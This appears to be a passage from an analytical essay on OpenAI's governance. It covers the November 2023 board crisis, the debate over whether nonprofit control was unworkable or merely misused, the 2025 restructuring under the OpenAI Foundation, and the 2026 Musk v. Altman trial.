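Whittemore stated no conclusion about nonprofit governance in either newsletter or in any of his known show notes from the crisis, but his framing suggests that he blamed the directors more than the structure. "Dumbest Palace Coup Ever" criticizes how people behaved, as does his question about whether lawyers and communications staff had finally become involved. After the deal, he wrote that Altman and the board still had much to do in "restoring and building back trust". If he had thought that a charity could never govern an AI company, he would probably have called for a different structure then.

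This is an inference from a few sentences, and he may have argued otherwise on air. In early December he read out an article urging OpenAI to return to its nonprofit roots, which at least shows that he considered the question open.

Whittemore returned to the subject in May 2025, when OpenAI abandoned a plan to remove the business from the charity's control. He wrote in the show notes for *OpenAI Gives Up On For-Profit Conversion* that OpenAI would keep the nonprofit in control but remove the limits on investors' profits. He did not say whether he approved. His title makes the decision sound like a surrender, while Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described Altman as having got partway to his goal. No written comment by Whittemore on the 2026 trial has turned up.

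### Unworkable, or badly used?

One explanation for the board's defeat is that the structure was unworkable. Willison thought the fundamental issue was that OpenAI was "weirdly shaped", with a nonprofit that owned a for-profit arm. The nonprofit had legal control, but it depended on investors for computing power and on employees whose wealth was tied to the value of the business. Both groups would lose money if the directors put the mission ahead of the company, so on this view the board could not use its power for anything important without losing it.

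The other explanation is that the directors had adequate powers and used them badly. They acted with the haste that WilmerHale criticised, did not prepare Microsoft or the staff, and refused to give examples of what Altman had done even as the company neared collapse. That left Altman and his supporters to shape the public account. In *OpenAI Part 5*, an episode of a podcast series on the company, the journalist Huet (2024) credits Altman's return to his "expert political maneuvering", but the board's mistakes made it much easier.

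The second explanation has a serious problem. Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the evidence against Altman and knew it better than anyone, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. If the evidence did not keep them on the board's side, publishing it might not have kept the other 700 signatories. But they signed when OpenAI's survival was in doubt, and a board that had explained its decision on the Friday might never have reached that point. A public explanation could also have made Microsoft more cautious about offering Altman a job.

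The directors' mistakes probably explain why they lost so quickly and why the staff were so united, but the structure left them with nothing to fall back on. Even a well-prepared board would have needed a case strong enough to outweigh the share sale, Microsoft's licence and the staff's freedom to leave. Evidence of fraud might have been enough, but it would have been much harder to persuade people with a long list of disputed conversations.

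Nonprofit control can still be useful. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* (2025), Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, wanted most directors to have no direct or indirect financial stake in the business, and wanted the board to have its own money, independent staff and access to information. The old board had poor access to information because it relied on Altman's own executives to find out what he was doing. A board with its own staff could have investigated for months and gone to Microsoft with a finished report.

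### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have settled the argument by ending nonprofit control and making the charity a minority shareholder that mostly made grants. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority over the charity, objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would stay in control.

In 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, the litigator Tyler Whitmer argued that turning the business into a public benefit corporation would greatly weaken the charity, regardless of what OpenAI promised. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, whereas the old subsidiary had put the charity's mission ahead of profit.

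The final version, in October 2025, partly met this objection. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the directors of the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. It holds about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion according to OpenAI, while Microsoft holds about 27%. The mission legally takes precedence over profit on questions of safety and security, and the Foundation's safety and security committee can order OpenAI to halt the release of a model.

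In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Whitmer called the loss of the charity's exclusive control "poignant", but considered the concessions a significant win compared with the "flagrant misappropriation" OpenAI had first proposed. One weakness was that the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves, because its board and the company's had nearly the same members. At the start, only the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board and not on the company's.

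The attorneys general evidently thought nonprofit control was worth saving, which counts against the view that it was unworkable. But the old board didn't lose because it lacked formal powers, so giving its successor more of them doesn't address the cause. Employees can still leave, and OpenAI needs investors more than it did in 2023. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the restructuring removed the biggest bottleneck to progress, access to computing power.

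The committee's power to stop a release may be more useful because it is narrower. The old board's strongest sanction was to dismiss a popular chief executive, which put the whole company at risk. Delaying one model costs money and annoys people, but few would resign over it. The committee could also give technical reasons for a delay without exposing a colleague who had confided in it.

### Musk v. Altman

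The trial in spring 2026 might have tested nonprofit control. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and, by its account, gave it $38 million, accused Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying its charitable mission. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he testified, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). He wanted the court to limit OpenAI's transformation into a business.

On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust also failed, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, according to PBS.

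The court ruled on deadlines and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so neither Altman's supporters nor the old board's can claim that the ruling vindicated them. It left the 2025 structure in place and OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, free to prepare a stock market listing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) judged that the case had harmed both sides.

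The exhibits are more informative about November 2023 than the verdict is. They include texts in which Altman repeatedly pleaded to attend board meetings during his brief removal, and the directors refused. They had every right to refuse, and they had reason to meet without him while deciding whether to reverse his dismissal. But they had not heard his side before voting to remove him, and by the time he sent the texts he was negotiating with the support of Microsoft and nearly all of OpenAI's staff.
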